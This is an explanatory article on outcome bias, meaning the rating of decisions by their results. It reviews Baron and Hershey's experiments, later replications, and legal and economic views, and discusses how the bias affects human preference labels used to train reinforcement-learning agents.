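# Outcome bias: judging decisions by how they turned out, and what it does to human comparisons of agent behavior

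## Decisions, outcomes and the comparison of agent segments

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the rater knows everything the decision maker knew. In the standard example, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have this operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

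Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked a group of students to rate the physician's decision in both versions. The researchers had picked the 8% figure after pilot tests so that the choice would look difficult. On average, the students rated the decision higher when the patient lived, although the physician had made the same choice from the same figures in both versions.

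The same problem occurs in the training of artificial agents. In one common method, people watch two short clips of an agent's behavior and pick the better one, and their choices become training data. Chance often affects how a clip ends. If two agents act equally well but one is luckier, a person comparing their clips is in much the same position as a reader of the two bypass stories.

*Decision quality* is how good a choice was, given the information available at the time. The *outcome* is what happened afterwards. *Luck* is the difference between what happened and what it was reasonable to expect from that choice. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who called a decision "a bet." In the bypass case, decision quality depends on the 8% risk, the five extra years and how much the pain matters to the patient, and whether he survives is luck.

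A poor choice can also turn out well. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, imagine two people who buy lottery tickets, only one of whom wins. Both tickets had the same expected payout, so the winner chose no better than the loser. If anything, both deserve blame for playing, since lotteries on average pay back much less than they cost, as *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* (2020) points out. The same article counts a failure to obtain information against the quality of a decision. A physician who never looked up the death rate has decided badly even if the patient recovers.

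### Who knew what

Whether a judge is wrong to let the outcome affect the rating depends on what the judge knows. Baron and Hershey sort the relevant information by who holds it. *Actor information* is what only the decision maker knew when deciding. *Judge information* is what only the evaluator knows when judging, usually the outcome. *Joint information* is what both know.

Suppose a judge knows only that a physician operated and the patient died. The physician had also examined the patient and seen test results, which are actor information because the judge lacks them. The death is evidence about what those results showed. A judge who does not know the odds can reasonably assume that the operation was riskier for a patient who died than for one who lived. Baron and Hershey accept this reasoning, and write that when a judge knows only the outcome, it is a fair first guess that a disaster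 such as a space-shuttle accident came from bad decisions.

The result carries no actor information if the judge is told the 8% figure and that the physician had nothing else to go on. The judge can then infer nothing from the death about what the physician knew or how well the physician reasoned, so if the rating still drops, the result itself must have lowered it. An *outcome effect*, meaning any difference in ratings between good and bad results, therefore counts as *outcome bias* only when no actor information is left. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), which reports a repeat of the bypass study with 692 people, similarly describes the unbiased judge as someone who uses only the information the decision maker had.

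Baron and Hershey illustrate the condition with cards. Someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown make-up learns a little about the deck. They learn nothing if they draw it from an ordinary shuffled deck and return it, because they already know the proportion of red cards. In the same way, an outcome is informative only while there is something left to find out.

Hindsight bias is an error about probability and is distinct from outcome bias, though the same judge can show both. Kneer and Skoczeń (2022), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, describe hindsight bias as exaggerating how far someone could or should have anticipated a harmful outcome. For example, a judge hears that the patient died and comes to think the risk must have looked higher than 8%. A judge who accepts the 8% but still rates the physician's decision lower because the patient died shows outcome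 bias.

### How agents learn from comparisons

*Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a description of its situation, and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state. In many tasks this *transition* is partly random, so the same action in the same state can lead to different states. Each step is scored with a number called a *reward*, and the agent's task is to maximize the total. In one driving game that researchers use, a vehicle on a grid loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin it picks up and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

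For a game like that, writing down the reward is easy. It is much harder for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, two tasks that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give as examples. Their way around the difficulty was to have people compare pieces of behavior and to work out the reward from the comparisons. It runs as a loop:

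1. The agent acts in its environment, and the program cuts *segments* out of the recording. A segment is a short run of states and actions in order.
2. A *labeler* watches two segments as clips of one to two seconds and picks one, or marks a tie, or marks "can't tell".
3. The program stores the answer as a *preference label*: (1, 0) if the labeler preferred the left clip, (0, 1) for the right, (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. It throws out the "can't tell" answers.
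4. A neural network adjusts its estimate of the reward to fit the labels collected so far.
5. The agent trains to earn as much of this estimated reward as it can, which produces new behavior to compare.

The method needs little human time. The contractors in the 2017 study took three to five seconds to compare an average pair, and the about 900 comparisons that taught a simulated robot to do backflips took less than an hour.

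Step 4 needs an assumption about how people choose. This is the *preference model*, a formula that turns a guess about the reward into the probability that a labeler prefers one segment to the other. The usual formula gives each segment a score and looks only at the difference:

$$P(\text{labeler prefers segment 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_1 - \text{score}_2)}}$$

If two segments have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring segment's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting the estimated reward to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. The penalty is about 0.05 if that probability was 95% and about 3 if it was 5%, so confident mistakes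 affect the fit most.

The formula does not specify what the score should be. Most work uses the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the segment. Other proposals use regret, which is the expected reward the agent lost by choosing badly, or the change in expected return, which also counts how much better or worse off the agent is at the end. The choice matters because a label records only which clip a person preferred, so researchers have to build an assumption about the reason into the preference model.

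Researchers are still developing ways to learn from segments. *SP3O* (2026) uses preferences between segments to estimate the difference in their returns, then improves the agent directly from that estimate, without a separate reward estimate. Chatbots are a partial exception to what follows. According to Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, most human feedback on language models has concerned single responses, where the differences between preference models largely disappear. They expect the differences to matter more as language models learn to make longer series of decisions.

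### What a state is worth

A clip of a second or two often ends before the outcome is decided, and its last state matters because it affects what is likely to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, take chess as an example. If only winning is rewarded, a few moves from the middle of a game contain no reward, but a person comparing two such segments will consider who is likely to win from the final position of each.

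Two quantities make this precise. The *state value*, $V^*(s)$, is the total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it acts as well as possible. The *action value*, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines both quantities for any way of choosing actions, and the star marks their values under the best one. In any state, $V^*$ equals the $Q^*$ of the best available action. A worse action has a lower $Q^*$, and the difference is the expected reward lost by choosing it.

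In one version of the driving game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit. Suppose the vehicle is at a fork. One branch is a plain road that reaches the destination in 20 moves. The other is a tunnel that takes one move to enter and leaves the vehicle either 4 or 24 moves from the destination, with equal probability. There are no coins nearby, and the vehicle cannot turn back from either branch.

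The road is worth 50 − 20 = 30 points. The expected score is 50 − 4 = 46 points from the near exit and 50 − 24 = 26 from the far exit. These average 36, and moving into the tunnel subtracts 1 point, so the tunnel is worth 35. The tunnel is therefore the better choice, and $V^*$ at the fork is 35.

| First move | Where it leads | Reward for the move plus $V^*$ of the new state | $Q^*$ of the move | Luck |
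|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 4 moves from the destination | −1 + 46 = 45 | 35 | +10 |
| Tunnel | 24 moves from the destination | −1 + 26 = 25 | 35 | −10 |
| Road | 19 moves from the destination | −1 + 31 = 30 | 30 | 0 |

The last column measures luck, following an expression in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) for the effect of chance on a single step. The expression is the reward for the step plus the value of the state the agent reached, minus the $Q^*$ of the action it took. Pan and Schölkopf derive much the same quantity by treating chance as an imaginary second player that moves after the agent and picks the next state. The agent is responsible for its own moves, and luck is what the second player's moves add or take away.

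### What the label records

Suppose two vehicles reach the fork and both enter the tunnel. One comes out 4 moves from the destination and the other 24. Both made the best available choice, but the first is now 20 points better off. A labeler comparing the two clips by the choices made would mark a tie. If the labeler instead picks the vehicle at the near exit, the label reflects chance, and nothing in the stored data shows this.

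Comparing the road with an unlucky trip through the tunnel is even more awkward. The vehicle on the road made the worse choice, by 5 points on average, but finished 5 points ahead. Labelers who judge the choice would therefore give this pair of clips the opposite label from those who judge the result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can express either kind of preference, and that training or the design of the labeling screen can push them toward one or the other.

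Whether preferring the lucky vehicle is a bias depends on who knew what, as it did with the physician. A labeler who doesn't know that the exits are random may reasonably take the near exit as a sign of good navigation. The agent may also have actor information, for example if it has learned from thousands of earlier trips where a tunnel tends to lead. How much labelers know varies widely. Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips of it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught their subjects the full scoring rules and had them drive the vehicle around practice maps. That put the subjects much closer to the position of readers of the bypass story, who know everything the physician knew.

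Views differ on how a labeler should compare two agents that choose equally well when chance gives one of them a better final state. One view is that the labeler should mark a tie, because preferring the luckier agent is an error that goes into the training data. The opposing view is that the way a segment ended is fair evidence about the choices in it, because labelers seldom know everything the agent had to go on.

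## The case that judging a decision by its outcome is an error

The view that equally good choices deserve a tie rests on an argument first made about human decisions. Baron and Hershey open their paper with a 1662 passage by the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who objected to blaming people for harm caused by chance when they had acted as wisely as the circumstances allowed. Decision analysts, who advise people on choices under uncertainty, regard this point as basic. Ward Edwards called a decision a bet and wrote that judging it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome."

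### Stakes and odds

The stakes are how good or bad each possible result would be, and the odds are how probable each one is. If we count only years of life and treat the life expectancies as exact, refusing the operation gives the bypass patient 10 more years. Accepting it gives him a 92% chance of 15 years and an 8% chance of none, which averages 13.8. The operation is therefore better by 3.8 years on average, even without counting relief from pain. A man who dreads dying this year could reasonably weigh the years differently and refuse. But whatever weights he uses, whether he actually survived doesn't belong in the calculation, because nobody knew that when the physician had to choose.

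Baron and Hershey argue that a result nobody could foresee cannot have improved the decision, and that it gives no direct help to the next person who faces the same choice. A physician can follow the rule "operate when the risk is 8% and the gain is five years," but not the rule "operate on the patients who will survive."

An experimenter can measure the error without deciding whether an 8% risk is too high. If two groups of raters see the same figures but read about different results, any real difference between their average ratings means that at least one group misjudged the decision.

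The claim concerns only the quality of a decision, and Baron and Hershey accept that there can be good reasons to punish people more when they do more harm. It also applies in full only when the judge knows what the decision maker knew. Much of the evidence that existed in 1988 did not meet both conditions. Walster had found in 1966 that people held a driver more "responsible" for an accident when the damage was worse, but they may have taken the word to mean deserving of punishment. In a 1981 study by Mitchell and Kalb, nurses read about a colleague who left a bed railing down, and they judged her differently if the patient fell. But a fall is also evidence about things the story left out, such as whether the patient was alert. Baron and Hershey therefore asked about the quality of the thinking and stated the odds.

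*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) applies the same argument to language models and objects to scoring their decisions against recorded outcomes. It accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

### Medical decisions with stated odds

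In Experiment 1, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania each rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). A rating of 0 meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. Baron and Hershey reminded the students to evaluate the decision itself. Fourteen of the cases formed seven pairs, and the two cases in each pair described the same decision with different results. Baron and Hershey spaced the members of each pair as far apart in the list as they could.

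On average, the students rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it turned out well. The physician's bypass decision averaged 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. So students rated the same choice roughly "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" when the patient lived, and about as good as the opposite choice when he died.

The widest gaps came in two pairs for which the right answer is known. A patient has disease A or disease B with equal probability, and the physician must pick one of two tests. Test 1 correctly identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B. Test 2 correctly identifies 86% and 98%. Treatment always works for A, but for B it works only one time in three. If treating the wrong disease never works, the chances of success are:

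$$\text{Test 1: } 0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.5 \times 0.80 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.593$$

$$\text{Test 2: } 0.5 \times 0.86 + 0.5 \times 0.98 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.593$$

The tests are equally good, so the correct rating for choosing Test 1 is 0. The students' average ratings in the two pairs were −0.07 and −0.22 when treatment succeeded, and −1.30 and −1.35 when it failed.

One pair showed no bias. A physician ordered a worthless test for a foot infection and then treated the patient regardless of its result. The students rated the decision to order it at 1.15 if the infection cleared up and 1.20 if it did not.

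Every student saw both members of each pair, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the gap smaller. Students gave equal ratings in 46.4% of the pairs, favored the success in 44.3% and favored the failure in 9.3%. They may also have suspected that a physician knew more than the story said, which would make the gap larger. That suspicion is less plausible when the patient makes the decision, and the gap was smaller for patients' decisions (0.48) than for physicians' (0.80). The gap for patients' decisions was still too large to attribute to chance, and nearly all the students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count.

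Experiment 2, which mainly tested an explanation of the effect, used 41 students and a finer scale from −30 to 30. The gap for the surgery cases was 4.97 points when a physician decided and 4.15 when a patient did. The experiment also added a case about a woman with a 5% chance of cancer. She and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of women without cancer, so a positive result would raise her probability only to about 17%. Since that is too low to justify treatment, the physician should skip the X-ray.

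The students disagreed. They rated skipping the X-ray at −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. They rated ordering it at 16.8 and 11.2 in the same two cases. The result affected their ratings of both decisions, but they wrongly rated ordering the X-ray higher whichever result they read about. Hiding the result would have removed the outcome bias but not this larger mistake.

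### Gambles on a roulette wheel

Medical decisions are rarely this simple, and the students may not have believed that the stated figures were all there was to know. For Experiment 3, Baron and Hershey switched to gambles. They told 40 students to assume that a fair roulette wheel determined every result and that the person choosing knew no more than the students did. In one story, a man who visits a property can choose either $200 or an 80% chance of $300 as his prize. He learns the gamble's result even if he takes the $200.

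The table gives the average ratings for all four pairs of options, again from −30 to 30.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Took the riskier option and won | Took the riskier option and lost | Took the safer option; the other would have lost | Took the safer option; the other would have won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 for certain | 80% chance of $300 | 7.5 | −6.5 | 15.1 | 9.3 |
| 25% chance of $200 (he wins) | 20% chance of $300 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
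| $100 for certain | 50% chance of $200 | 3.0 | −8.9 | 18.1 | 12.4 |
| $20 for certain | 10% chance of $200 | 2.1 | −4.2 | 14.6 | 8.7 |

Someone judging by stakes and odds would give each choice the same rating whether it won or lost. The students rated the riskier choice 9.91 points higher on average when it won. That is about twice the gap between successful and failed surgery on the same scale, even though there is nothing more to find out about a fair wheel. The comparison is rough because the students and the stories were different. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people rate failed decisions lower only because they suspect the decision maker overlooked something.

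In the last two columns, the students' ratings changed with the result of the gamble even though the man had turned it down. A man who takes the certain $200 has $200 in either case, but the students rated his decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. This gap averaged 5.03 points over the four pairs. It may matter for labelers because they always see two segments. If both vehicles start from the same fork, each clip shows what might have happened if the other vehicle had chosen differently.

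The students judged the choice as well as the result. They rated the man who took the certain $200 and missed out on $300 higher (9.3) than the man who gambled and won (7.5), even though the gamble was worth $240 on average. They favored the cautious choice, and the result then raised or lowered their ratings.

### Whom to trust with the next decision

Luck with one patient does not help a physician choose well for the next. In Experiment 4, Baron and Hershey asked 29 students to rate the physician's decision and predict the physician's future competence. The students rated competence from 0 to 100, where 50 was the middle of the profession in the United States, and were asked to imagine that prospective patients would use the ratings to choose a physician. Some people in a pilot study had mentioned surgical skill as a reason to count the outcome, so the researchers specified that the physician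 only made the decision and that staff at a large hospital carried out the procedure.

After Baron and Hershey left out the answers of students who thought that outcomes should count, a good result raised predicted competence by an average of 3.41 points and the rating of the decision by 2.90 points. These results are weaker evidence than the gambles, because the students gave equal competence ratings in 62% of the pairs and one pair accounts for more than half of the total gap in competence. In that pair, the risk of heart surgery was 12% in one study and 4% in another, and predicted competence was 77.8 after a success and 66.2 after a death. In the other five pairs, the gap ranged from −0.6 to 2.9 points.

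People who see the same case twice with different results may guess that the researcher wants them to take the result into account. In Experiment 5, Baron and Hershey therefore gave each of 111 students in a class on decision making only one result.

Each student imagined a classmate choosing a deck of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each, and a black card would win them nothing. The ordinary deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the mystery deck had an unknown mix. The classmate chose twice, using a different deck each time, and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after reading about these choices and their results, the students stated whether they would let the classmate make two more choices for them, on terms ranging from being paid $5 to paying $5.

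In half of the versions the classmate began with the mystery deck, and in those the loser made the better decisions. If every mix of cards is equally likely at the start, drawing one red card raises the chance of red on the next draw from the mystery deck to about two-thirds, and drawing one black card lowers it to about one-third. The chance with the ordinary deck is always one-half, so switching to it is the right decision after a loss but not after a win.

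| What the classmate did | Students more willing to let the classmate decide | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck first, won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck first, lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck first, won twice | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck first, lost twice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Of the 111 students, 67 did not change their minds, and many wrote that it was all luck. Of the 44 who did, 38 moved in the direction of the result, and the pattern held when the loser had chosen better. Only a few students mentioned that the first card contained information about the mystery deck. Most therefore seem to have missed what made the better decision good, and those who changed their minds seem mostly to have gone by the result. The experiment does not show that people recognized a good decision and rated it lower anyway.

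### The 2023 replication

Groups of 20 to 111 students are a small sample for a general claim about human judgment. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited from an online labor market. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Each person read one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed. Before giving a rating, everyone had to answer four questions about the story correctly, including one about the 8% death rate, so nobody can have overlooked it.

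On the scale from −3 to 3, the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The patient's averaged 1.76 and 0.90. Aiyer and colleagues report these gaps as values of *d*, a common measure of the size of an effect:

$$d = \frac{\text{average after success} - \text{average after failure}}{\text{standard deviation of the ratings}}$$

The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from their group's average. For the physician, it was 0.84 after a success and 1.55 after a failure, which combine to about 1.25. Dividing the gap of 1.36 by 1.25 gives roughly the reported *d* of 1.10. For the patient, *d* was 0.77.

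If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 1.10 would mean that a random person from the success group gives a higher rating than a random person from the failure group about 78% of the time, and a *d* of 0.77 would mean about 71%. These are only approximations, because people who read about a failure disagreed much more than people who read about a success. The failure group's average therefore combines the ratings of people who still approved of the decision with those of people who turned against it.

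For the 1988 bypass cases, Aiyer and colleagues calculate a *d* of 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient. Comparing these with the 2023 figures doesn't show that the bias has doubled or tripled. The 1988 students rated both versions and could repeat their first rating, whereas each participant in 2023 saw only one version. There are also several ways to calculate *d* when the same people give both ratings, and the results can differ widely. In the 1988 data, a gap of 0.90 points on the physician's bypass decision gives a *d* of 0.53, but a smaller gap of 0.70 points over all the cases gives a *d* of 0.90. The second *d* is larger because it comes from a test statistic, which depends on how much the gap varied from student to student and not on how widely the ratings were spread.

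The 2023 study also used online workers instead of students, and one story instead of 15. The bad result was described less severely, since participants read only that the operation failed, whereas in 1988 they read that the man died.

Showing each person one result instead of both does not always change the size of the bias much. *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* (2018) reports ratings of a doctor's decision on a scale from 1 to 7. When each person saw both results, the gap between ratings for good and bad results was 0.37 points for people reading in their native language and 0.48 for those reading in a foreign one. When each person saw one result, the gaps were 0.42 and 0.54. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* (2023), a sample of 409 people rated decisions with good results 1.75 points higher, with a *d* of 0.73. The direction of the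 effect is consistent, but its size varies a great deal with the material.

Aiyer and colleagues repeated an experiment by Baron and Hershey, and neither version had a group that rated the decision without learning how it turned out. We therefore can't tell from their figures whether success raises a rating, failure lowers it, or both. When the choice was between two equally good tests, ratings after a success were close to the correct answer of 0, which suggests that failure lowers ratings. But students who saw no result might have missed that answer too. In the card experiment, Baron and Hershey did measure willingness beforehand, and it rose after wins and fell after losses. However, the students learned the classmate's choice and its result at the same time, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

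### A survey in which the failed decision was the better bet

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a much larger sample of 2,058 people in the United States. Each person answered about 500 questions over several weeks, including one version of the bypass case. People who read that the operation succeeded rated the physician's decision 1.66 on average, while those who read that the patient died rated it 0.88. About four weeks later, the same people rated the same version again, and the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The gap lasted, but the repeat is not an independent confirmation because nobody new took part.

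The survey was meant to test whether language models can imitate particular people. Toubia and colleagues gave a model, GPT-4.1 mini, each participant's other answers and had it rate the decision as that person would. The simulated participants all approved of the decision, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two outcomes. The researchers suggest checking whether simulated participants express more trust in the medical profession than real people do.

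The two versions of the story differed in more than the result. According to the paper's appendix, the death rate was 8% in the version where the operation succeeded and 2% in the version where the patient died. In the questionnaire for the later round, the versions also differ in life expectancy. The operation raises it from 65 to 70, as in 1988, on the page *Block: Outcome bias - success*, but from 65 to 75 on the page *Block: Outcome bias - failure*. The paper's appendix prints 70 for both.

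By the questionnaire's figures, counting years as before, the successful physician chose a gamble worth 13.8 years on average over a guaranteed 10 years. The physician whose patient died chose a gamble worth 19.6 years (0.98 × 20) over the same 10. The second decision was much better, but people rated it lower.

The survey is therefore not a clean measurement of outcome bias. Its gap of 0.78 points combines two influences that pull in opposite directions:

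$$\text{observed gap} = \text{effect of the result} - \text{credit for the better odds}$$

If people gave any credit for the lower risk and the longer life, the effect of the result alone must have been larger than 0.78 points. It is impossible to tell how much larger, so this figure should not be compared with the 1.36 points that Aiyer and colleagues found. Some researchers create such a mismatch deliberately. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (2021) pairs good results with rather bad decisions and calls the approach conservative, because a rater who cares only about decision quality would favor the decisions that turned out badly.

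Treating 0.78 as a minimum assumes that better odds never count against the physician. They might for a reader who doubts the stated risk. A death is more surprising at a 2% risk than at an 8% risk, so it gives that reader more reason to wonder whether the physician missed something.

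## The case that outcomes are fair evidence about a decision

A reader who takes the patient's death as a sign that the physician missed something is reasoning from the result back to the decision. This is often sound in ordinary life. A hospital board reviewing a death seldom knows everything the physician saw and thought at the time, so the death may be among the best evidence it has.

### What a result reveals about a hidden choice

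Suppose the board knows only that a physician operated and how the operation ended. At the start it thinks the decision was as likely to be good as bad. It also knows from past cases that good decisions of this kind succeed 90% of the time and bad ones 70% of the time. Out of 100 such decisions, 50 are good and 5 of those fail, while 50 are bad and 15 of those fail. Only 5 of the 20 failures follow a good decision, so a failure should lower the board's probability that the decision was good from 50% to 25%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figure, and 56% after a success:

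$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.25$$

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.56$$

A success changes the board's opinion less than a failure does because most bad decisions succeed too. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a result should count. It is the probability of the result if the decision was good, divided by its probability if the decision was bad. The ratio is 0.1/0.3, or one-third, for a failure and 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for a success. The board multiplies its starting odds that the decision was good by this ratio to get its new odds, so even odds become one to three after a failure.

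A single result is still weak evidence about a decision. If the board called every success a good decision and every failure a bad one, it would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The board's earlier confidence also matters. If it was 95% sure the decision was good, it should still be 86% sure after a failure.

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, followed up their earlier experiments by asking when it is sound to judge a decision by its outcome. According to Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, they concluded there and in a 1995 paper that an outcome can be a valid but imperfect sign of decision quality whenever the decision maker has, or should have, more information than the judge. The second condition covers the physician who never looked up the death rate.

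They also criticized studies of judgment by outcomes for failing to establish that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A." Applied to decisions, the argument would be that bad decisions tend to fail and this one failed, so it was probably bad. The board that started at 95% shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. But if bad decisions fail more often than good ones, a failure does justify thinking less of the decision.

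### When the judge knows the odds

Now suppose the board has the physician's whole file, and the 8% death rate sums up everything in it that bears on the risk. Board members may still disagree about the decision, because they can differ on how many years of life the relief from pain is worth. But members who approve and members who disapprove must give the same probability that the patient would die. The likelihood ratio is therefore

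$$\frac{P(\text{death} \mid \text{good decision})}{P(\text{death} \mid \text{bad decision})} = \frac{0.08}{0.08} = 1$$

The ratio for survival is 0.92/0.92, which is also 1. Multiplying odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so neither result should change anyone's view of the decision. When all the information is joint, the argument from inference doesn't support counting the outcome.

This holds only if the judge knows both the facts and the odds they support. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, describes an analyst who has all the data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one formula in the analysis. One version of the formula gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. Unsure which is right, the analyst gives each version a 50% probability. If an exposed person then gets cancer, Bayes' rule makes it 99.9% probable that the first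 version was correct. The analyst has learned nothing about what anyone else knew, but can now conclude that the data pointed to cancer all along. It is therefore reasonable to think worse of a manager who had the same data and dismissed the danger.

Hedden defends hindsight bias, but the argument also applies to ratings of decisions, including some of the 1988 evidence. In the case of the two equally good medical tests, a student who couldn't do the calculation had some reason to take a failure as evidence that the physician had picked the worse test. But a single failure is weak evidence of that, and the gaps in ratings were more than a full point. The argument doesn't apply to the bypass case, because the students were given the 8% figure.

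A labeler can be in the same situation as the analyst. A weak chess player can see the whole board and still not know whether giving up a queen was brilliant or foolish, and learning who won helps them judge.

### What courts do with results

Judges and juries regularly assess decisions after the harm has happened. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) begins with *Sherrod v. Berry*, a case a US federal appeals court decided in 1988. A police officer approached a car that held a robbery suspect and another man, the driver. The driver reached into his coat, and the officer shot him dead. The officer later described a quick movement, as if toward a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this, and the driver had no weapon.

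The majority held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer couldn't have known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. An unarmed man has less reason to reach suddenly into his coat, so the missing weapon makes the officer's account somewhat less probable. This reasoning uses the result as evidence about what the officer saw, which was in dispute, so it doesn't require the officer to have known the driver was unarmed.

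Wittlin's general test is a likelihood ratio applied to legal evidence. A result is relevant to the extent that one side's account makes it more probable than the other's does. Wittlin accepts that outcome bias is real, and would have judges in jury trials weigh the value of such evidence against the risk that jurors will overrate it.

Sanchirico sets two conditions for using an accident to infer what someone knew. That person must have been in a position to know about the danger, and must now be unable or unwilling to tell the court everything. A manufacturer sued over an unsafe product often meets both.

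To show the reasoning, Sanchirico proposes an experiment with two urns of 100 balls. One urn has 75 red and 25 black balls, and the other has 25 red and 75 black. The experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws one ball, shows it privately to the first group, and puts it back. The first group should then be 75% sure that the urn is the mostly red one if the ball was red, and 25% sure if it was black. The second group knows the procedure but not the ball's color, so it gives a 50% chance that the first group saw red.

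The experimenter then draws a red ball in front of everyone. The second group should now be 75% sure that the urn is mostly red, and should revise its view of what the first group saw:

$$P(\text{first group saw red}) = 0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625$$

If the mostly red urn stands for a dangerous product and the public draw for an accident, the accident raises the probability that the manufacturer had seen a warning sign from 50% to 62.5%. The increase is modest because both the warning and the accident are imperfect evidence of the danger.

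Jurors may revise their views by more than this, or by less. Sanchirico points out that if they draw too little from a result by sound reasoning, an irrational reaction to it could make up the shortfall. In that case, training them out of the reaction would make their verdicts worse. Some evidence suggests that people err in both directions. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, asked people to judge whether auditors had been negligent and compared their answers with what Bayes' rule implied, given each person's own starting beliefs. People reacted too strongly to a bad result when the correct probability of negligence was fairly low, and too weakly when it was fairly high. So when some of the facts are hidden, a drop in ratings after a failure doesn't by itself show that the judge overreacted.

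### Paying for results when effort is hidden

Giving weight to outcomes can also improve future decisions. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) is the classic analysis. An employer wants a worker to take care but can't see whether the worker does, so pay can depend only on things the employer can observe, such as whether a project succeeds. Holmström's *informativeness principle* is that pay should depend on an observation if and only if it adds information about the worker's effort beyond what the employer's other observations provide.

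With only two levels of effort and an employer who doesn't mind risk, the best pay *s* after a result *x* satisfies

$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left(1 - \frac{P(x \mid \text{careless})}{P(x \mid \text{careful})}\right)$$

Here *u′* is the value to the worker of one more dollar, and λ and μ are positive constants. An extra dollar is worth less to a well-paid worker, so the left side grows as pay grows. Suppose careful work succeeds 90% of the time and careless work 70% of the time. The expression in large brackets is about 0.22 after a success and −2 after a failure, so the worker should earn more for succeeding. If care did not affect the chance of success, the expression would be zero after either result, and pay should not depend on the result.

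Suppose, for example, that an employer pays a bonus for success, and that taking care costs the worker $100 worth of trouble but raises the chance of the bonus by 20 percentage points. A worker who goes by average earnings will take care if the bonus exceeds $500, so an employer who offers $600 can expect care. If the project fails anyway, the employer has good reason to blame bad luck but should still withhold the bonus. The employer can't tell an unlucky failure from a careless one, so a worker who could count on the bonus after an unlucky failure would have little reason to be careful.

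Paying for results can therefore be right even when the employer thinks no worse of the worker who failed. By the same principle, employers should adjust pay for any luck they can observe. If a landowner knows that a hailstorm ruined the crop, the farm manager's pay should allow for it. If the landowner can see exactly how carefully the manager worked, the harvest provides no further information about that care, and tying pay to it only exposes the manager to risk.

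Baron and Hershey make a similar case about punishment. It is usually hard to find out what somebody knew, and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. They add that even when the court does know, basing punishment on the harm might set a clearer precedent for others.

A preference label works somewhat like a bonus, because training leads the agent to produce more of what labelers choose. But labelers can see the agent's actions in the recording. By Holmström's principle, the final state should count only to the extent that labelers can't judge those actions directly.

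### Blame, liability and moral luck

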